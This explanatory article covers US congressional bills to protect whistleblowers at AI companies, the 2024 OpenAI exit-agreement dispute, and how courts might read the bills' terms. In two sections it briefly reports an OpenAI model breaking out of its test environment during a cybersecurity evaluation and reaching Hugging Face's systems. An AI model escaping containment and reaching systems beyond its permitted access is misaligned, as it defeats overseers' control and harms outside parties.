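# Federal AI whistleblower protection bills in the United States Congress

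## How US law protects private-sector whistleblowers

Since May 2025, members of the United States Congress have proposed several bills to protect people who report dangers, security lapses or lawbreaking at the artificial intelligence companies they work for. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the main bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), on 15 May 2025. A companion bill, H.R. 3460, was introduced in the House of Representatives the same day. A proposed amendment to the annual defense bill and a broader draft law on AI have since included similar protections. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

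Federal law usually protects private-sector workers who warn of a danger only if a statute covers their industry or the kind of wrongdoing they report. No federal statute specifically covers AI work, and the bills respond to that gap.

### At-will employment and retaliation

Private employment in the United States is normally "at will". Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, without notice, for any reason or none, and the worker may quit just as freely. Every state except Montana starts from this rule. Statutes make exceptions, such as the ban on firing someone because of race or sex. Whistleblower laws add another exception by forbidding employers to fire workers in retaliation for reports that the law protects. Employers may still fire those workers for other reasons.

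The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, handles most private-sector retaliation complaints. The retaliation it recognizes includes dismissal, demotion, cuts in pay or hours, threats, harassment and blacklisting (interfering with a person's chances of finding other work). To find that an employer broke the law, OSHA has to establish that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew of or suspected it, that the employer took adverse action, and that the protected activity caused that action. If a company lays off a whole team and learns only afterwards that one member had written to a regulator, it has not retaliated against that person.

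These laws generally don't protect workers from retaliation outside the employment relationship, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the House of Representatives on working with whistleblowers. The office gives the example of an employer that sues a former worker for defamation. Even a weak lawsuit can be very expensive for the worker to fight.

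Formal victories are also rare. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, shows that 891 retaliation complaints to OSHA ended well for the worker in fiscal year 2023. The two sides settled 868 of them. In the other 23, OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. Most workers who get anything therefore use the statute as leverage to negotiate a settlement.

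### Protected disclosures and reasonable belief

A protected disclosure is a report for which a worker cannot lawfully be punished because its content and recipient both meet the statute's conditions. A worker who reports covered misconduct to someone the statute does not cover can still lose protection. Some laws protect reports only to a short list of recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), while others also protect disclosures to the public. Many private-sector laws also protect reports to a supervisor.

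Under the standard of reasonable belief, the law protects a worker who had good grounds for a report, even if it proves mistaken. *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), by the Congressional Research Service, describes the fullest case law on this standard, which comes from federal employment. The test is objective and depends on whether a "disinterested observer" could reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing, given the facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out. The employee needs more than a sincere belief but does not need definitive proof.

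An engineer who finds two conflicting sets of safety results might wrongly conclude that a manager falsified one of them, when the second set came from a different product. The engineer's report still qualifies for protection if another person with the same files could have drawn the same conclusion, but probably not if a label on the first page explained the difference.

Employees also do not have to wait for the harm to occur. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, protects reports of a potential violation if it is "real and immediate". The Board reasoned that a stricter rule would make employees choose between speaking early without protection and staying silent until the violation happened, at the risk of sharing the blame for it. The protection does not cover reports of trivial violations or minor slips in the course of conscientious work.

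### One law per industry

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employees. Congress has legislated sector by sector, often after a scandal. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes laws covering nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's older *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* counted forty federal laws, eleven of them enacted after 1999. OSHA enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal laws, on subjects including pipelines, food safety and money laundering.

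These laws differ in their filing deadlines, procedures, burdens of proof and compensation. The time limit for filing a retaliation claim ranges from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the law for federal employees. Some statutes allow a jury trial, while others provide only an administrative hearing.

There are also gaps in protection between agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, invites the public to report fraud and anticompetitive conduct. GAO found that the commission has no statutory power to protect people who do so, and OSHA has no authority to take up retaliation complaints arising from those reports.

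Technology workers are among those without a whistleblower statute specific to their industry. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests that they may be able to rely on general laws when the facts fit, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects reports of unsafe working conditions, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which deals with corporate fraud.

### Two models: federal employees and corporate fraud

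Two statutes show the range of what Congress has been willing to protect. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian employees of the federal executive branch when they report lawbreaking of any kind, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, abuse of power by officials, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger need not be illegal, so the Act protects a government scientist who reports a lawful program because they believe it is about to make people seriously ill.

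Congress passed the act because an earlier law, from 1978, had not worked well. Senator Carl Levin, its sponsor, cited surveys in which 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who kept quiet for fear of reprisal had risen from 20 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1983. But in 2000 a federal appeals court denied the new act's protection to reports of facts already known, and in 2001 it held that an employee who confronts a wrongdoer about the misconduct has made no "disclosure". Congress overrode both rulings in 2012, after the act's loose wording had worked against employees for more than a decade.

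The act's main limitation is that it does not cover private companies or certain federal agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects some private-sector whistleblowers. Its whistleblower section, which OSHA reproduces in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to companies that have registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, and to many of their subsidiaries. An employee may report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or someone else in the company with power to investigate, but the section does not list the press.

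The employee may report a much narrower range of conduct than a federal civil servant can. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The list does not include danger to the public. A worker who suffers retaliation complains to the Labor Department under a procedure that Congress first wrote for airline employees. A worker who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and legal costs.

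The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects warnings about danger only when they come from government employees, while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers company employees who report fraud but not those who report other dangers.

### A dangerous model that breaks no law

A recent incident shows who is covered by neither. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

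The Whistleblower Protection Act would not help, because it covers federal employees and this employee works for a company. Sarbanes-Oxley would help only if the company came under the SEC's registration or reporting rules and the employee reasonably believed that the weak test environment involved fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Poor containment of an experimental model is neither. The employee might still be protected if the company had assured investors that its testing was secure, since a false assurance could be securities fraud. Protection would then depend on what the company had told its investors and hardly at all on how dangerous the model was. The Occupational Safety and Health Act concerns hazards to workers, and this hazard was to people outside the workplace.

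Sayidali and colleagues conclude that the employee's position is unclear. They advocate stronger protection, and Koch runs an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, but LawAI, a legal research institute, reads the statutes similarly. It sees the lack of protection for reporting dangers that break no law as a significant gap, and considers filling that gap the most important thing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do.

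A separate federal law partly fills this gap by protecting employees of government contractors and grant recipients. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, these employees may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Its summary of the law requires mismanagement and legal violations to relate to a federal contract or grant, but does not state this condition for dangers. Staff who report a dangerous model may therefore be protected if their AI company sells to the government, but not if they work for a competitor without federal contracts or grants.

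State law may also protect employees who disclose AI risks. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that whistleblower statutes are not their only protection. Courts in most states, for example, let workers sue if they are fired for a reason that violates clear public policy, though that claim is harder to make when the employer has broken no rule. Most state whistleblower statutes also protect only reports of legal violations, and the few state laws written for AI companies set their own conditions.

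### How a bill becomes law

Closing the gap takes an act of Congress. Members sometimes publish a discussion draft to collect comments before they introduce a bill. Once introduced, the bill receives a number, beginning with "S." in the Senate or "H.R." in the House, and goes to a committee. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. Most bills go no further than this stage because the committee doesn't act on them.

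S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee when he introduced the bill, so he could not put it on the health committee's agenda.

A bill that leaves committee needs a majority vote in each chamber. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 senators must usually vote to end debate first. Both chambers must pass the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

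Sponsors can avoid some of these hurdles by attaching their text to a bill that Congress feels bound to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. A proposal that would never get floor time on its own can become law this way, because few members will vote down the whole defense bill over one amendment. However, when negotiators from the two chambers settle on a common text, they can drop whatever they disagree on.

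Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse. Their sponsors may reintroduce them in the next Congress, but the bills get new numbers and must start the legislative process again.

The table below lists the main proposals and the latest recorded stage of each. S. 1792 has not advanced since its referral to committee in May 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, which also lists a seventh sponsor, Senator Elissa Slotkin. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page also places the bill in committee. The cosponsor count for the House bill comes from the American Institute of Physics page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the release of the draft that became known as the Great American AI Act. The table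 also includes three broad bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes these bills as the serious contenders in early December.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 | Grassley (R), Coons (D), Blackburn (R), Klobuchar (D), Hawley (R), Schatz (D), Slotkin (D) | In Senate committee since 15 May 2025 |
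| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460 | Cosponsors: one Republican, six Democrats | Introduced in the House, 15 May 2025 |
| Amendment to the 2027 defense bill | Grassley (R), Coons (D) | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Before Congress, not passed, 4 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | New bill, week of 4 December 2026 |
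| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft, week of 4 December 2026 |

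## The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024 and the response in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act grew largely out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The next month, current and former staff published an open letter. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to a federal regulator, and Grassley wrote to the company. When he introduced the bill a year later, his office's press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cited his letter to OpenAI as background.

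### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from disparaging the company to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation, and the ban had no end date. They also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", so those who kept quiet because of the agreement could not say that was the reason. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all damages OpenAI might incur. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements since 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post that quotes the clauses.

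Former employees disagreed about how much the agreement ruled out. According to the post, a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships banned anything that might damage the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, thought the clause only stopped people from taking those relationships for themselves. One signatory wrote that they had always assumed the agreement permitted reasonable, factual criticism, and now understood from legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. The National Labor Relations Board had also sharply restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2023, though not for supervisors, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman ‘genuinely embarrassed’ by OpenAI’s ultra-restrictive NDAs* (2024).

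Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office finding that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

Technology start-ups often pay staff largely in equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already received. But in its separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep theirs. The release included the promise not to disparage the company.

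Vox's second report described how OpenAI pressured people who hesitated to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer. After one man declined to sign and sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which shareholders in a private company can sell their shares for cash. That would have left him with equity he had no obvious way to sell.

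### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, and his work included forecasting AI progress. He later lost confidence in the company, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that OpenAI should spend more effort on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving its models. Kokotajlo said that Altman agreed but that little changed.

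Kokotajlo also said that Microsoft had tested an unreleased OpenAI model in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a joint safety board, and that the board did nothing when it found out. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this when the report appeared. Even if Kokotajlo was right, skipping a review that the two companies had set up voluntarily would not necessarily have broken any law.

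He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME reported about $2 million. In replies to a forum post by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

Even after his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. He could say that the company was reckless, but he could not freely publish the internal documents that might have persuaded a skeptic.

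### What OpenAI withdrew

Vox published its first report on the exit agreements on 17 May 2024. Altman apologized the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

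On 22 May Vox published documents that made these statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that contained the threat. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that held employees' equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and to decide who took part in tender offers. Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Both executives approved the papers by signing them, but they may not have read every clause.

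On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless they and the company had each promised not to disparage the other. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused.

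A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not promise that people who had refused to sign could take part in the sales. The release emails also differed from person to person. One recipient pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. Another wrote to the company for permission before announcing his release, because he still seemed bound not to mention the agreement.

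The dispute about what Altman knew resurfaced in April 2025, when 12 former employees tried to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied directly to employees about how much he knew of the agreements and his part in them. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor. The court rejected the brief because it did not help with the legal questions then before the court, and made no finding on Markov's accusation.

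### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

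The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
3. They would support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
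4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

In the fourth request, the signatories conceded that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". This gap matters more in AI than in an older industry such as aviation, where a serious hazard usually breaches some existing safety rule. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the group without charge, told the New York Times that employees were an important line of safety defense, which would fail if they could not speak without retribution.

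OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. This reply did not address the main complaint that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them.

Removing the non-disparagement clause did not solve this problem either. One former employee who had signed it argued in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that confidentiality agreements did more than the clause to prevent criticism, because they covered anything a person had seen inside the company. The clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. The former employee also described informal pressure, such as the fear that a laboratory would collaborate less on research or make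 life harder for a critic's colleagues.

### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

The next complaint relied on existing law. On 1 July 2024, a representative of one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, about a formal complaint they had recently filed alleging that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), they wanted the commission to investigate the earlier agreements immediately and to check whether OpenAI's efforts to correct them complied fully with the commission's rules.

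The commission was a logical place to complain because its Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from imposing agreements that impede reports to it. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the commission can act against an agreement even if it has never silenced anyone. The commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

Neither OpenAI nor the Securities and Exchange Commission immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A commission spokesperson later declined to say whether any complaint existed, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*.

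The whistleblowers had also given their letter to Grassley's office, which passed it to reporters. Grassley had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade, mostly in connection with federal agencies. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to regulators. He also cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date it had set itself.

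He asked three questions and wanted answers by 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions? If so, he wanted copies of the new agreements.
- How many employees had asked since the start of 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had the company let them?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced in that time, and how had they ended?

The first question checked whether OpenAI had kept the promises it made in May. The second addressed the central complaint, since an employee who must ask an employer's permission before contacting a regulator reveals the plan to report by asking. Grassley's staff had asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July, before he sent the letter.

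Five senators also wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask about OpenAI's efforts to build safe and secure AI, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked for details of the company's whistleblower and conflict-of-interest protections to learn whether "federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

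### Which grievances reached the bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, addressed the letter's main legal complaint. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the bill would protect people, including current and former employees, who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers from AI. They could not waive this protection by contract.

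The sponsors did not adopt the request for a right to warn the public. In remarks his office published (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2025), Grassley listed Congress, federal agencies and supervisors as the recipients of protected disclosures. He added that the legislation was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements" or ending companies' right to confidentiality. The bill would therefore protect an engineer who took an internal safety report to a federal agency, but not one who gave it to a newspaper. This limit makes the bill easier for companies to accept, but it also makes employees rely on officials to act, and the letter's signatories had doubted that government oversight was effective.

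The bill also does not require companies to set up the anonymous channel that the signatories wanted. It addresses retaliation against people who make reports and leaves companies to design their own reporting systems.

The bill does not mention equity, which gave OpenAI its power over Kokotajlo. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might read the bill's general wording to cover the loss of vested shares, but might also dismiss the value of shares in a private company as speculative. They propose adding one sentence that would make it unlawful to take back equity in retaliation.

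OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he would not sign a contract, so a law against retaliation for protected disclosures would have helped him only if he could tie the threat to an earlier report, such as his warning to Altman in 2023. A general plea to take safety more seriously might not have been specific enough to count as a protected disclosure.

### Later disputes over dismissals

OpenAI has also dismissed two employees who had raised warnings, each time giving a reason unrelated to those warnings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, had written a memo criticizing its cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. By his account, as summarized by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, the material was not confidential, and the company told him he would have kept his job if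 not for the memo. The bill would cover reports of security weaknesses only if the weaknesses could let outsiders acquire advanced AI technology.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Altman had announced in October 2025. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety, and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement to the Wall Street Journal, as carried by The Currency. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. No public finding has established which account is right.

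The timing is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it, since an employee who raises concerns can also commit misconduct. If the bill had been law, Beiermeister could have asked the Labor Department to examine OpenAI's reason for firing her. She would first have had to show that her objections concerned a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger, not just a product decision she thought unwise.

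## Which disclosures the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would protect a worker's report only if it was a "lawful act", concerned an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", and went to a person or body listed in Section 3(a). Section 2 defines both kinds of problem. The worker needs only a reasonable belief that one of them exists.

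### Security weaknesses that expose the technology to theft

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines an AI security vulnerability as any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. Nobody has to have stolen anything, and the worker does not have to show that a theft would hurt the public. For example, an engineer who discovers that former contractors can still log in to the server holding the company's newest model could report it even if the company was already closing the accounts.

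The word "emerging" limits the definition to technology that is comparable to, or better than, what people generally consider state of the art at the time of the lapse, in performance, complexity or autonomy. A model that led the field two years ago may have fallen well behind, and a weakness that exposed it would then fall outside the definition, even if the model could still help a criminal. Employees of a company whose best model trails its competitors' might have no reportable security vulnerability. "Comparable" leaves some room for models slightly behind the leaders, but the bill does not specify how much.

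If someone stole the older model, the employee might be able to report the theft as an AI violation. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, and an AI violation includes any breach of federal law related to AI development, whether or not the employer committed it. This part of the bill would still not protect the employee for reporting a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

The bill is also not entirely clear about which assets its theft provision covers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, read the provision as covering both model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and algorithmic secrets. The bill defines emerging technology as an "artificial system", meaning software or another tool that runs on AI. Weights fit that definition easily, but a document describing a training method fits less well.

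The bill's definition of a security vulnerability concerns outsiders acquiring the technology, so flaws in a model's behavior generally do not count. A model that helps users write malware is dangerous, but nobody acquires the technology when it does so. Most engineers would call it a security failure that an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, but the breakout did not give an outsider the model. An employee who had warned about the test environment would have needed to rely on the bill's protection for reports of danger, unless the same weakness also exposed the model to theft.

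### Breaches of federal law and neglected dangers

One kind of AI violation is a breach of any federal law or regulation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This is very broad because a breach has to meet only one of the two conditions. Lying to investors about a model's abilities is related to AI. Failing to pay overtime to the people who label training data has little to do with the risks of AI, but the company arguably commits the violation during AI development. A court might require a closer connection to AI.

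Federal law places few duties specifically on AI developers, so employees would mostly rely on general laws, such as those on fraud, discrimination and exports. A company's breach of its own safety rules is not enough on its own to make a report protected. Luskin would extend the definition to include failures to follow internal safety and security protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example. Her proposal would help employees who can show that a company broke its safety commitments but can't show that it broke the law. It could also lead companies to make fewer commitments, since employees could report breaches of each one.

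The other kind of AI violation is a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security or to public health or safety. The company need not have broken any law, which the National Whistleblower Center considers particularly significant for an emerging technology. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999, when it was unclear whether its practices were legal. By the time the courts had decided, other sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal status until 2005.

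In a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), the bill's lead Democratic sponsor said he had long worried that technology companies knew much more about the risks of their products than regulators and independent researchers did. Protecting reports of dangers that break no law could give the government more of that knowledge. The Great American AI Act draft, which has its own whistleblower provisions, defines an AI violation more narrowly than the bill does.

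### What counts as artificial intelligence

The bill's definition of artificial intelligence is broad and partly circular. It lists five things the term "includes", such as systems that learn from data and systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning. Four of the five descriptions begin with "An artificial system", which the bill defines as software or another tool that uses machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence". Today's language and image models clearly qualify because they use machine learning, but the definition is little help in deciding whether a disputed program counts as AI.

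The definition of an AI system excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. This presumably leaves complaints about ordinary software unprotected. A popular chatbot is also a common commercial product, but the best argument for covering it is that AI is the product itself, whereas "embedded" suggests a product with some other main purpose. A chatbot inside a word processor is harder to classify. The same definition includes AI "integrated into another system", so a court would have to explain how integrating AI differs from embedding it.

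The exception for commercial products matters most for reports about security, because it applies directly to the term "artificial system", on which the definition of an AI security vulnerability depends. The definition of an AI violation uses the term "artificial intelligence", which also includes "a set of techniques, including machine learning", with no exception for commercial products. For example, an employee might report that a navigation app's AI is sending drivers onto a collapsed bridge and that the company is ignoring the complaints. The bill lists navigation apps as an example of an excluded product, but the employee could argue that the danger comes from the company's use of machine learning.

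### How courts have read "substantial and specific danger"

The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, so a court would naturally start with decisions about federal employees. The most detailed case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, who told the Washington Post in 2003 that her force did not have enough officers to protect the public. The Interior Department dismissed her the next year.

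The Merit Systems Protection Board at first rejected Chambers's claim because reasonable people could disagree about police budgets. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the Board had used a test meant for claims of gross mismanagement. A warning of danger can be protected even when it concerns a policy decision. This ruling would help employees of AI companies, because a company could describe almost any product release as a judgment on which experts differ.

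The Federal Circuit returned to the case in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) and applied three factors: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Chambers had said that accidents were increasing on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement because she had identified a serious harm and its cause, and the harm had already begun. Her expertise in public safety also made her belief more reasonable. But the law did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure alone does not reveal a danger.

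Employees can also report a danger before anyone is hurt. One of the earlier decisions the court listed protected a designer of body armor. He had reported that real mines were far more powerful than those he had been told to design against, so soldiers relying on the armor could be killed or maimed. An AI engineer has a similar complaint if she learns that her company is about to release a model to everyone after testing its safeguards only against unskilled attackers.

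However, the court excluded dangers that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions". It considered likelihood and timing in judging whether a danger is specific, and severity in judging whether it is substantial. Because the danger must be both, even a very severe danger may not qualify if it is remote. A general warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction would therefore probably fail, unless the employee could connect it to a particular system and explain how harm might follow fairly soon. Bullock and Arnold also expect the bill not to cover highly speculative fears. Employees could reply that the bill covers dangers that AI "may" pose, but they would still have to show that the danger was specific.

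This is a limitation for people mainly concerned about systems that do not yet exist. The standard is much easier to meet for people worried about a current model. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe, and the standard is far below the catastrophic-risk threshold in California's AI law. The standard is also not new to private employers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that Illinois uses nearly the same phrase in a law protecting employees in every industry.

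### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

Federal employees may report a danger itself, but under S. 1792 an AI worker would have to report the company's failure to respond to it appropriately. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. They argue that whistleblowers would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is and finding out could take years of litigation, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

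Section 3(a) protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. That standard applies to the company's response as well as to the danger, so the worker does not have to prove that the response was inadequate. A cosmetic fix would not defeat the claim if another engineer with the same information could reasonably have thought it too weak.

The worker would still have to justify two beliefs instead of one, which may be difficult at a company that restricts information to those who need it. A tester may know what a model can do but know nothing about the safeguards another team is building.

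The phrase causes a more serious problem with early warnings. Suppose a tester discovers a danger in the morning and tells her manager that afternoon. The company has only just found out, so it has not yet failed to respond. If the manager fires her then, she will struggle to show that she reported a failure. Her lawyer could argue that the warning was still information "regarding" an AI violation because the company went on to ignore it, or that firing her was itself the failure. Both arguments stretch the text. Her case would be stronger if she had waited a month and then complained that nobody had acted, even though the law is meant to reveal dangers early.

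There is a reasonable case for some limit of this kind. Developers test models partly to find dangerous abilities, and a company that finds one and delays the release has done what it should. If the bill covered every danger, an employee could send the test results to a regulator and reveal valuable secrets while colleagues were already fixing the problem. Bullock and Arnold, who want a balance between disclosure and trade secrets, describe the clause without objecting to it.

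That concern applies only to reports made outside the company. Congress could keep the phrase for reports to the government and drop it for reports to supervisors, which would protect the tester who warns her manager on the first day. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the phrase altogether, which would be simpler and would make the bill consistent with the law for federal employees.

### Who may receive a report

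Section 3(a) protects reports to:

- the "appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, or any regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- the worker's supervisor;
- anyone else working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct, stop it or otherwise deal with it.

It also protects workers who start, testify in or help with an official investigation.

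The list closely follows the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 U.S.C. § 1514A) but is more generous. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a colleague who receives a report must have authority to act on it. S. 1792 would also protect an employee who was reasonably mistaken about the colleague's authority, as can easily happen in a fast-growing company.

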